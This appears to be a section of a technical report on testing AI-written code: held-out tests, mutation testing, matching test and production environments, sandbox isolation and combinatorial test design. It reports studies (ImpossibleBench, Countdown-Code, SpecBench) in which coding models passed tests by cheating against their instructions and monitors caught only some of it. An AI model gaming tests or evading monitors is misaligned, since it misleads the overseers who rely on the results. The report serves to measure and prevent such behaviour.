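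Seeing the code may still help a model choose inputs. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe a trade-off between finding inputs that reveal errors in a faulty program and predicting the correct outputs without a correct solution to consult. A team could therefore have a model that has read the refund function suggest inputs, such as discounted orders, and have someone who has seen only the refund policy supply the expected amounts.

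### Independent and sequential test generation

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that sequential generation produced more accurate and diverse test suites than independent generation. "Independent" here appears to mean that the model writes each test separately from the other tests, not separately from the code, so the finding is compatible with that of Konstantinou and colleagues. A model that can see its earlier tests can avoid repeating them. A team can apply both findings by having a model write the whole suite in one session that contains the description but not the code.

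Using several models to write the tests has had mixed results. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that had passed generated tests. When the tests came from three models instead of one, the trained model's scores rose by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but fell by 1 point in Python and 0.1 in JavaScript. These scores are only indirect evidence about the tests, because they measure what a model learned from the programs that passed. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that test suites designed around models' errors miss some mistakes that people make.

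### Are AI-written tests weaker than human ones?

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, August 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about AI-written tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written a tool called Extractor, along with 1,423 tests, over several weeks. Leith compared a sample of these tests with mostly human-written ones from Django and the data-analysis library Pandas.

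One of his methods used each project's history to reverse the code change that came with each sampled test. He then ran the test again and counted it as effective if it failed, as 96.6% of the Extractor tests, 97.7% of the Django tests and 95.4% of the Pandas tests did. At 95% confidence, Extractor's rate was at most 3.3 points below Django's.

Leith also had AI agents review the design of each test, and checked the most serious findings by hand. Critical flaws were rare, with six in 298 Extractor tests, five in 342 Django tests and one in 344 Pandas tests. The model version seems to matter. In Quay, an open-source project with AI-written tests, 10.3% of tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% of those by later models.

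These results are compatible with those of Konstantinou and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Leith treated the committed code as correct and measured whether a test fails when that code changes. Konstantinou and colleagues started with wrong code and measured whether a test reveals the fault. Leith would count the wrong refund test above as effective if the function and its test were added in the same change, because reversing that change would delete the function and make the test fail.

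The studies also used different models. Recent Claude models may copy fewer faults than the five models Konstantinou and colleagues tested, but Leith's methods cannot show this. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on faulty programs with the newer models. Leith also limits his conclusions to Python and to Claude, which he expects to be especially well trained in Python.

### Held-out tests

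A held-out test is one that the author of the code cannot see while writing it. It could come from a person who knows the refund policy, a model that has only the description, or a developer who turns a past incident into a test. The coding model may see the description, the function's interface and a few example tests, but it should not see the held-out inputs or their expected answers. If an agent can search the whole repository, the team has to store the held-out tests outside it.

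The description must also cover everything that the held-out tests require, or a failure may only mean that the model could not guess an unstated rule. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) followed this principle in 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another group rows, while a held-out test might do both in a single query. A reference program passed both suites for every task.

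Coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the held-out ones. For Claude Code, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in this study, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap tended to be larger for longer programs. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of reference code, but reached 100 points on some with more than 25,000. Length explains only part of the gap, since some short tasks also had features that interacted in difficult ways.

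Moving some combined tests into the visible suite reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it on a compiler task by 25 points. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases often became more severe.

Held-out tests also lose their independence as a team reuses them. If the shop tells the model which refund failed, the model can correct that case alone, and the test is then no different from a visible one. Even a bare "pass" or "fail" matters. The earlier limit of 3/n on the failure rate assumed that one program had passed n random tests. Suppose instead that the model submits up to 20 versions and the shop releases the first to pass. The chance that a version with failure rate p or higher gets through is then at most 20 × (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

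p ≈ 6/n

so for 3,000 tests the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. This calculation holds only if the model learns nothing beyond the overall result. Otherwise, the shop needs new random requests for the final check.

### Code fitted to visible tests

A model can also write code specialised to the visible tests or to details of the benchmark, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls visible-test overfitting. Passing the visible tests but failing held-out ones does not prove such overfitting. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that this can happen without any gaming, for example when the model makes an honest mistake on a difficult case.

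Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for the whole gap between visible and held-out test results, but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, features worked separately but failed in combination. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. In a rarer and more extreme case, a compiler passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same run had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search process chose the later version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

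In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this behaviour more directly. They changed tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description and told models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by violating its instructions. When one expected value was changed, GPT-5 passed this way on 76% of tasks from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of self-contained programming problems.

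These models are now old, and the tasks were designed to provoke the behaviour, so the rates do not show how often it happens in ordinary work. The later paper *Countdown-Code* reports results for a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on ordinary short Python tasks after it had been trained in an environment built for studying such behaviour. Of the model's solutions that passed the visible tests, 41% were confirmed to be cheating.

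Zhong and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the problem:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Rate fell to near zero, but models also solved fewer of the original tasks |
| Allow repeated submissions with feedback | Average rate rose from 33% to 38%, while success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83% |
| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% on self-contained problems |
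| Let the model stop and ask for a person | GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

Using another model to detect cheating was less reliable. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on self-contained problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. Hiding the tests doesn't depend on a monitor's judgement, and it hurts performance less if the model can still see some examples.

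### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also fail a correct program if it is too narrow, accepting only one way of writing the code, or too wide, requiring behaviour that isn't in the description. For the refund function, a narrow test might require a particular name for an internal helper function, and a wide test might require an unrequested email to the customer.

Both kinds of test appeared in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-reviewed repair tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports an audit in which at least six experienced engineers independently examined each of 138 tasks. They found serious problems with the tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were so narrow that they rejected many working solutions.

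One test for the code-checking tool pylint imported a function called get_annotation, so it could not run unless the solution provided a function with that name. Another task came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate problems. The task description mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three. Models often fixed the problem described and failed the tests for the other two.

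The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Such tasks are more likely to have faulty tests. The figure equals 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16% of the full 500.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to improve on this benchmark, but OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The audit covered the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, so about 220 would be broken. Overly strict tests were one cause.

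AI-written tests have similar problems. Gureja and colleagues asked programmers to review generated tests for 300 Python solutions. The programmers rated 21% of the tests as correct and complete, and 53.6% as correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Many of those solutions were probably correct, though the experts' tests may have missed faults in some.

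Faulty tests can also make the code worse. ImpossibleBench deliberately creates tests that conflict with the task description, as a flawed test suite does by accident. An agent that must pass every test then has a reason to ignore the description. To prevent this, the shop can require each test to cite the sentence in the refund policy that supports it. A person should decide any case the policy doesn't settle. Running the tests on a trusted older program also helps find overly strict tests, except where the new code should behave differently.

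### Checking that a test can fail

Some tests pass almost regardless of what the program does. Mutation testing looks for them by making small changes to the code, such as replacing a minus sign with a plus, and running the tests again. Each changed program is called a mutant, and a test that fails on a mutant "kills" it.

Suppose the shop has corrected its function to return the price minus the discount. A mutant adds the discount instead, so an order priced at 50 with a discount of 10 gives 60. A test that expects 40 for this order kills the mutant, but a test with a discount of zero does not, because adding and subtracting zero give the same result. If the mutant survives, the shop needs to add a test with a nonzero discount.

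Leith found a Django test that was meant to check for both an error and a warning, but the way it combined the two checks meant that the error prevented the warning check from running. Developers could have deleted the warning from Django and the test would still have passed. In Extractor, one test was supposed to show that an exact match took priority over a partial match, but its data contained only one item. When Leith removed the exact-match code, the test still passed because the partial match found the same item. Adding a second item with a similar name would fix the test.

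The share of mutants killed is harder to interpret. Extractor's full test suite killed 58.8%, and the tests for a similarly sized part of Django killed 58.3%. This suggests that the suites are similar, but there is no set percentage that makes a suite good. Leith cites earlier research that found this score was only weakly related to how well suites of the same size detect real faults. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them.

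Low scores are still useful for choosing which tests to inspect. Leith found defects in five of the 42 Extractor tests with the lowest scores and in none of the 25 with the highest. But a test with a middling score can still have a serious gap. One defective test killed more than half of its mutants but checked only one of the function's two branches. Almost all the mutants changed code outside the unchecked branch, so the gap had little effect on the score.

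Mutation testing also assumes that the original code is right. The incorrect refund test expects 50, so it would kill a mutant that returned zero. If a mutation fixed the function by subtracting the discount, the test would kill that mutant too, and its score would go up. Someone therefore has to check the expected answers against the refund policy before the score can mean much.

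## Reproducing the production environment

A team can reduce the risk that code passes on a test machine but fails in production by recording what production runs, building the test environment from that record on a clean machine, and comparing the two environments before relying on any test result. The team needs to repeat these steps whenever the code or the production system changes. *Environment-in-the-Loop* criticises current methods of updating old code for treating the environment as fixed, even though new code often needs a different version of a library.

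### Recording what production runs

The record should come from the running machines, because installation scripts and documents describe only what somebody meant to install. An engineer may have changed a setting by hand during an outage without writing it down. If the shop runs its refund service on several machines, it should record each one, since they may differ.

| What to record | Example of a difference | Possible effect on refunds |
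|---|---|---|
| System and library versions | Newer library on the test machine | The code calls a function that production lacks |
| Configuration | Autocommit only in production | A crash leaves a refund half finished |
| Processor | Fewer cores on the test machine | Two refunds rarely compete for the same order during tests |
| Memory limit | 16 GB in tests, 512 MB in production | The month-end refund job runs out of memory |
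| Time zone and locale | UTC in tests, Berlin time in production | A request at 00:30 counts as the previous day in tests, so a late refund passes |
| Permissions | Administrator account in tests | The service cannot save receipts in production |
| Network | Instant replies in tests, two-second delays in production | A request times out and the customer sends it again |
| Database version and size | 1,000 orders in tests, 50 million in production | Finding an order takes too long |

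Database size is easy to overlook because it often changes only how long an answer takes. Suppose the refund function finds an order by reading every row, and the database reads a million rows per second. With 1,000 test orders, the search takes at most a thousandth of a second. With 50 million, it can take 50 seconds and exceed a 30-second time limit.

Hardware sometimes needs a more detailed record. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which measures how much AI agents can speed up existing programs, gives the exact processor model, the number of cores, the special instructions the processor supports and the total memory. It also gives each task's share, which is four or eight cores and 4 to 32 GiB of memory. Both matter because a program runs on the machine's processor but can use only its share of the cores and memory. A refund service probably doesn't need this much detail unless speed is important.

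### Comparing the two environments

The team can run the same recording script in the test and production environments and compare the results line by line. Some differences, such as machine names and passwords, are necessary, so the script needs a list of those to allow. The team should remove any other difference or write down why it is harmless.

Gorinova and colleagues recommend submitting an environment hash with every benchmark score. A hash is a short code calculated from a file or description, and almost any change to the original produces a different code. Comparing two hashes is quick, but a mismatch doesn't identify which item differs, so the team still needs the full record. Comparing hashes also won't reveal differences in settings the record omits. If the shop's record leaves out the transaction mode, its hash will be the same whether autocommit is on or off.

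The shop can find such omissions by taking a version of the code that failed in production and running it in the test environment with the same request. If it doesn't fail again, the test environment lacks some condition that contributed to the failure, even if every recorded item matches.

### Packages that AI-written projects do not declare

Starting from a clean machine matters because packages left over from earlier work can hide missing dependencies. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI-written projects run on a clean machine. They gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, which produced 120 projects in Python, 105 in JavaScript and 75 in Java. Each prompt asked for complete code and a list of all dependencies with their versions.

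Before testing each project, the researchers reset the machine to the same 91 packages, 71 that came with Ubuntu and 20 they had added, including a tool that records what a Python program loads. They then installed only what the agent had listed and tried to run the project.

Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without any help. The share was 89% for Python, 62% for JavaScript and 44% for Java. Most of the 95 failures had little to do with the environment. Fifty had bugs in the code and 16 were too malformed to process, while only 10 failed because of a missing package and 4 because of a conflict with the system. Another 14 started but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully, and some of those may have been sound programs that the clean machine could not support.

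The models, which included Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so current agents may do better. The study also counted a project as successful if it ran, whether or not its output was correct.

A project's declared dependencies can leave out most of the packages it loads. In one successful project, a machine-learning program, the agent declared three packages: scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib. The code also imported NumPy, and when the program ran, it loaded 52 packages. The project worked without declaring NumPy because scikit-learn depends on it, and the installer fetches dependencies automatically.

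The problem is that the list fixes the versions of only three packages. The installer chooses versions of the other 49, and its choices can change from one installation to the next. Suppose that each of the 49 independently has a 5% chance, in a given month, of releasing a new version that the installer would accept. The chance that at least one changes within a month is then

1 − 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 92%

A test environment built in March and a production machine built in April would probably differ, even if both were built from the same package list. Vangala and colleagues recommend publishing a lock file, which gives the exact version of every package, including those the installer adds.

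It is less clear how typical this project is. The paper reports an average of 13.5 loaded packages for each declared one, but its figures for individual languages are inconsistent. The ratio for Python is 2.5 in one place and 12.3 in another, and the ratio for JavaScript is 1.0 in one place and 9.7 in another.

### Writing code for stated library versions

A team that has a full list of versions can include it in the prompt. Wu and colleagues used a benchmark called VersiBCB to test how well models use this information. They started with Python tasks that had a working solution in a known environment, then tried newer and older library versions until the solution failed, for example because a function's arguments had changed. An AI agent then repaired the solution and updated its tests for the changed versions. They built a separate environment for each task and excluded combinations of versions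 that could not be installed together.

The benchmark covers 36 libraries in 601 environments. In generation tasks, the model writes a program from a description and a list of versions. In migration tasks, it also receives a program that works with other versions. The table shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt and the share solved in at least one of five.

| Model | Generation, one attempt | Generation, five attempts | Migration, one attempt | Migration, five attempts |
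|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8% | 33.4% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.9% | 30.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 18.5% | 27.8% | 57.2% | 62.0% |
| CodeGemma (7B) | 0.6% | 2.7% | 13.5% | 49.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 solved 88.4% of the tasks in HumanEval+, an easier benchmark that doesn't specify library versions. The version requirements probably explain only part of the difference, because the tasks differ in other ways too. A fairer comparison would use the same tasks with and without the version requirements. The models are also old, so the scores don't show how often current models make such mistakes.

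Giving a model more information about the versions helped little. Adding relevant documentation to a small Llama model's prompt raised its score on generation tasks from 14.6% to 15.2%, or about two more tasks out of 335. Running the code in the right environment can help more. CodeGemma's first attempt at a migration task was rarely correct, but for half the tasks at least one of its five attempts passed. A team with a matching environment could identify the passing attempt by running the tests.

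Code that passes its tests today may break after the next library upgrade if it uses deprecated functions. These still work, but the library's developers advise against using them and may remove them later. On 82 migration tasks, the baseline model scored 64.6% when deprecated functions were acceptable and 42.7% when they were not, so about a third of its working programs relied on them.

Agents can also build environments. *Environment-in-the-Loop* cites a tool called ExecutionAgent that correctly configured 33 of 50 software projects, and proposes a system in which one agent changes the code, another builds and repairs the environment, and a third writes tests. But an agent with permission to repair the environment can make it less like production. If a refund test fails because a library is too old, the agent may install a newer one, and the test will pass on a version that production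 doesn't have. The shop should let the agent propose an upgrade, but accept the test result only after making the same upgrade in production.

### What containers fix and what they leave open

A container image bundles a program with its libraries and system files, so that the same image can run on a test machine and in production. An image of the machine-learning project would contain all 52 Python packages at fixed versions. The two environments match only if the team uses the same image in both. Rebuilding it from the same instructions a month later may fetch newer packages, and a label such as "latest" can later refer to a different image. Docker, a widely used container system, lets users select an image by a hash of its contents instead of a label.

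Containers normally share the kernel of the machine they run on. An operation that works on the test machine may therefore fail in production, even with an identical image, if the production kernel is a different version or has stricter security settings. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it can reproduce this part of the environment, but it uses more memory and takes longer to start than a container.

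The image also doesn't include the processor. Some numerical libraries choose instructions based on what the processor supports, which can change the last digits of a result. Core counts can also cause trouble. The machines in *Accelerate Bench* have 96 cores, which appear to software as 192 processors because each core can run two threads. A program that starts one worker for each processor it detects would start eight on a developer's laptop with eight processors, but could start 192 on one of these machines, even in a container limited to four cores.

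Other programs on the machine can slow a container down. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) avoids this by running services on a dedicated machine with no other load, giving each service fixed processor and memory limits, and averaging three measurements. This is a good way to compare two versions of a program, but production machines may normally run other programs at the same time. The shop could compare the versions on a quiet machine, then check whether either is fast enough on a busy one.

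Even experienced teams have trouble running environments that somebody else has prepared. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but the research organisation Epoch AI uses only the 484 it has validated on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI ran only 477 when evaluating o3 and o4-mini. Leaving out tasks makes the score less certain. A model that solved 334 of 477 tasks would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

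### How memory limits change test results

Container systems can separately set the amount of memory they guarantee to a container and the limit above which they kill it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the two set equal. This benchmark of command-line tasks recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task, and Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded the recommended memory, even for a moment. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

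Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, software and tasks each time. The table shows the three settings that Anthropic describes in the most detail.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amounts, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times the recommended amounts | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
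| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the limit prevented many crashes but barely changed the success rate, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4, which suggests that agents were solving tasks in ways that had previously been impossible. In one statistical task, for example, some models began by installing several large data-analysis packages. Under tight limits, they ran out of memory before writing any code, while a model that wrote the calculation with Python's standard library could continue.

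The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the success rate was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. Chance could explain part of this. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. If it was 1.5 for a run of all 500 problems, it would be about 2.2 for 227. The difference between two averages of ten runs would then have a standard deviation of

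2.2 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.0

so a gain of 1.54 is only about one and a half standard deviations. This is a rough check, because it borrows the variation from other models. Scores also rose at each increase in memory, which makes a real effect more plausible.

Time limits also affect scores. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing both memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time. Tasks run at the same time also shared one network connection, which slowed their downloads and left the agents less time to work. Gorinova and colleagues also cite an analysis by the company AI21 of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs, but they don't separate the effect of container resources from that of other settings and random variation.

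These experiments measured only agents at work, but a memory limit can stop the finished programs they write in the same way. Suppose the shop's refund job loads the whole day's orders into memory, which takes 300 MB on an ordinary day and 900 MB at the end of the month. The job would pass every test on a machine with 16 GB, but a 512 MB limit in production would stop it at the end of the month.

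For benchmarks, Anthropic recommends setting the kill limit somewhat above the guaranteed amount, so that brief peaks don't distort the comparison between models. The shop should instead copy both values from production, even if they leave no room for peaks, because its refund code has to run within them.

Testers also need to decide whether a memory failure counts. *Accelerate Bench* excludes runs interrupted by outside services but scores those in which the agent used too much memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which gives each run one processor and 4 GB, repeats runs interrupted by infrastructure errors such as container crashes. Repeating a run is reasonable if the test system caused the crash. But if the refund job crashed because it needed too much memory, repeating it until it passes would hide a fault that customers could encounter. The shop should therefore find the cause of a crash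 before discarding the result.

### Mocks, emulators, staging systems and real services

The refund service also depends on systems outside its container, such as a payment provider. Testers can replace these with a mock, which returns prewritten responses, or an emulator, which imitates the service's behaviour and keeps track of earlier requests. They can also test in a staging system, a copy of the whole production system that real customers don't use, or call the real service, often through a test account that moves no money.

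| What the code connects to | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mock | How the code handles a chosen answer, including a rare error | Wrong assumptions about the real service |
| Emulator | Faults in a sequence of requests, such as refunding an order twice | Features and limits that the emulator lacks or gets wrong |
| Staging system | Wrong settings and faults between the shop's own programs | Effects of production's full traffic and data |
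| Real service | How the service behaves now | Failures that testers cannot trigger on demand |

A mock is only as accurate as its author's knowledge of the service. Suppose the payment provider answers "pending" for refunds above 1,000 euros, but a model writes the refund function as if the answer were always "accepted" or "rejected". If the same model writes the mock on the same assumption, the mock will never return "pending", and the tests will pass. The tests can instead replay answers recorded from the provider, but the recordings can become outdated. The shop can send a few requests to the provider's test account each day and compare the answers with those from the mock.

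Mocks still have an advantage over more realistic systems because testers can use them to trigger rare failures on demand. One particularly harmful failure occurs when the provider pays a refund but the connection breaks before its answer arrives, because the shop may then pay again. The real service might fail this way once in a million requests, and testers can't trigger it, but they can make a mock do it in every run.

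Emulators often differ from the real service in details that seem unimportant. Some teams run PostgreSQL in production but test with SQLite because it needs no server. Their tests may then use a different transaction mode from production, as happened with the double refund. Running the real database in a container removes this difference with little effort, so an emulator is more useful for services that the team can't run itself.

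Staging systems can come closest to production, but they cost the most to maintain and tend to drift from it. Engineers may fix a setting in production and forget to change it in staging, or give staging a smaller database to save money. The shop should run its comparison script on staging as well.

With any of these systems, testers should check what changed as well as what the program reports. In its guidance on evaluating agents, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that claims to have booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A refund test should likewise read the order's status from the database and look for the payment in the provider's records.

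### Checking that the test environment is isolated

Copying production closely can be dangerous. If the shop copies production's configuration file into the test environment, it also copies the address and password of the live database, so a test that deletes old orders could delete real ones. The risk is greater with AI agents, which may try unexpected commands. People can also wrongly believe that an environment is isolated, as in the evaluations that led to the breaches disclosed in July 2026.

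The safest test environment has several barriers. It should have its own passwords, which production systems reject, and its network should block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. It should not share disks, message queues or email accounts with production. Its payment account should be unable to move real money.

The team then has to test these barriers from inside the environment, using the same account and tools as the code or agent under test. It can try to:

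- connect to the live database by name and by numerical address
- log in to a production system with the test passwords
- open an outside website and look up an outside domain name
- send an email to an address outside the company
- request credentials from the internal address that many cloud providers offer to programs on their machines.

Each attempt should fail unless the team has deliberately allowed it. The team should test domain-name lookups as well as websites, because a network that blocks web traffic may still answer lookups, which a program can use to send data out. The team should attempt only harmless actions, such as opening a connection or reading a record created for the test.

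A failed connection attempt may also mean that the checking program is broken, so the team should run the same program from a machine that has access and confirm that it connects. If it fails there too, its failure inside the test environment is not evidence of isolation.

The shop can also look for leaks from the production side by putting a customer name that no real customer has into every test request, then searching production's database, logs and outgoing email for it. This may reveal a connection that nobody thought to test, such as a nightly job that copies test orders into the live accounts. If the search finds nothing, there could still be leaks in places it didn't cover or from tests that haven't been run. The team should repeat both kinds of check after every change to the network, passwords or configuration.

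Internet access can also make test results misleading, because an agent may find a published solution instead of writing its own. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, reports that one model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the company restricted internet access and hid the projects' history. Some tasks need the internet, and *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, gives its containers full access. For the refund service, the shop could allow access to a fixed collection of packages and block everything else, so the agent can install what it needs without reaching live systems.

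## Combining test inputs with environments

Even if the shop thoroughly tests legacy requests on its current servers and ordinary requests on its old servers, it could still release a fault that appears only when an old server receives a legacy request. To find such a fault, testers have to test combinations of inputs and environments. The number of combinations grows quickly, so they have to choose which ones to run.

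### Why varying one thing at a time fails

Suppose that ordinary requests make up 95% of the shop's traffic and legacy requests 5%. The current environment handles 80% of requests, and an old one, not yet replaced, handles 20%. A request's format does not affect which environment receives it, so the share of each combination is the product of the two shares. The refund function fails on half of the legacy requests in the old environment and never fails elsewhere. It therefore fails on 0.5% of production requests.

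| | Current environment (80%) | Old environment (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request (95%) | 76% of traffic, no failures | 19% of traffic, no failures |
| Legacy request (5%) | 4% of traffic, no failures | 1% of traffic, half fail |

A tester who changes one thing at a time runs legacy requests on the current environment and ordinary requests on the old one. These tests cover both formats and both environments, but no number of runs will reveal a fault that occurs only when legacy requests run on the old environment. Microsoft's checks before its November outage had a similar gap, because they rarely combined heavy load with machines that had many cores.

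Random draws in production proportions can find the fault, but only 1 in 100 lands in the failing cell. The chance that 300 draws all miss the fault is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. A third plan runs 20 requests in each of the four cells, for a total of only 80 runs. Its chance of missing the fault is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

| Plan | Runs | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy on current, ordinary on old | Any number | 100% |
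| Random draws in production proportions | 300 | 22% |
| 20 runs in each cell | 80 | About 1 in a million |

The last figure assumes that the 20 runs are independent. If failure depends on the request's content, the tester needs 20 different legacy requests drawn at random, because sending one request 20 times would leave a 50% chance of missing the fault.

If 10 of the 80 runs fail, all of them in the last cell, the raw failure rate is 12.5%. Weighting each cell by its share of traffic, as before, gives 0.01 × 50% = 0.5%, since the other cells had no failures. This estimate is rough because 20 successful runs in the largest cell are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% in that cell, which would add more than 10 percentage points to the total. The shares also have to come from counts of each combination of format and environment. If the old environment received 60% of legacy requests,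 perhaps because the same customers use both, the last cell would hold 3% of traffic and production would fail on 1.5% of requests.

### Covering arrays

Four factors with three values each make 3⁴ = 81 configurations, and ten such factors make 59,049. A covering array is a much smaller set in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength, and an array of strength 2 gives pairwise coverage. For the refund service, nine configurations are enough to cover every pair:

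| Run | Request format | Server | Database version | Time zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | Current | 15 | UTC |
| 2 | Ordinary | Old | 16 | Berlin |
| 3 | Ordinary | Trial | 17 | Tokyo |
| 4 | Legacy | Current | 16 | Tokyo |
| 5 | Legacy | Old | 17 | UTC |
| 6 | Legacy | Trial | 15 | Berlin |
| 7 | Bulk | Current | 17 | Berlin |
| 8 | Bulk | Old | 15 | Tokyo |
| 9 | Bulk | Trial | 16 | UTC |

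There are six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice has nine pairs of values, so the array has to cover 54 pairs. Each run covers six, so nine runs can cover all 54 only if no pair appears twice.

Larger arrays usually repeat some pairs but save even more runs. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of 34 on-off settings. These have about 17 billion configurations, but 33 tests cover every combination of three settings. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of factors, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the strength, meaning the number of factors in each combination to be covered. Adding factors therefore adds few tests, while raising the strength by one multiplies the number of tests by about v.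 Random selection can also cover all the combinations, but it needs more tests. For ten factors with four values each, a covering array includes every three-way combination in 151 tests, while random selection needs more than 900.

Some combinations cannot exist, and the team has to exclude them before it builds the array, because a run that cannot start would leave all its other pairs untested. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 36 combinations of operating system, browser, network and database. One rule makes two of them invalid, and nine tests cover every valid pair among the other 34.

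A team can put input and environment factors in one array, as above, or make a separate array for each and run every input test on every configuration. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, ten configurations cover all pairs of platform values among 72 possible platforms. With 15 input tests that cover every pair of input values, running each test on each configuration would take 150 runs. These runs would test every pair of input values with every pair of platform values, while a single pairwise array guarantees only that any two values appear together in some test.

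### Faults that pairwise coverage misses

A pairwise array can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined. The four factors have 108 combinations of three values, and the nine runs include only 36 of them. For example, run 5 sends a legacy request to an old server in UTC, so it would not reveal a fault that also requires Berlin time.

A second set of nine runs can cover some of the missing combinations. If the shop keeps the first three columns and replaces UTC with Berlin, Berlin with Tokyo, and Tokyo with UTC, the new runs still cover every pair and add 27 combinations of three values, for a total of 63. Run 5 would now use Berlin time and could reveal the fault. Covering all 108 takes at least 27 runs, because any three factors have 27 combinations of values and each run covers only one of them.

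Tests can miss an intermittent fault even when they include the pair of values that triggers it. In the earlier grid, one run of a legacy request in the old environment would miss the fault half the time. One fault can also hide another. If the trial server crashes at startup, runs 3, 6 and 9 don't test the other values they contain, so the shop has to repeat them after fixing the crash.

An array covers only the factors and values that testers list. They have to divide quantities such as file size or free memory into ranges, and the tests may miss a fault that occurs only in part of a range. An array of settings also does not include the order of events, such as a crash between two database writes. In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) considered "Mandelbugs", faults that depend on indirect conditions such as timing.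 They concluded that combinatorial tests are likely to find these faults only if those conditions are present during testing.

### How many factors real faults involve

The value of pairwise testing depends on how many real faults take more than two values to trigger. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied 329 error reports from a large NASA data system in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, and compared them with earlier findings on medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 NIST guide added network security software. The table shows the percentage of failures triggered by at most a given number of conditions.

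| Conditions needed, at most | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

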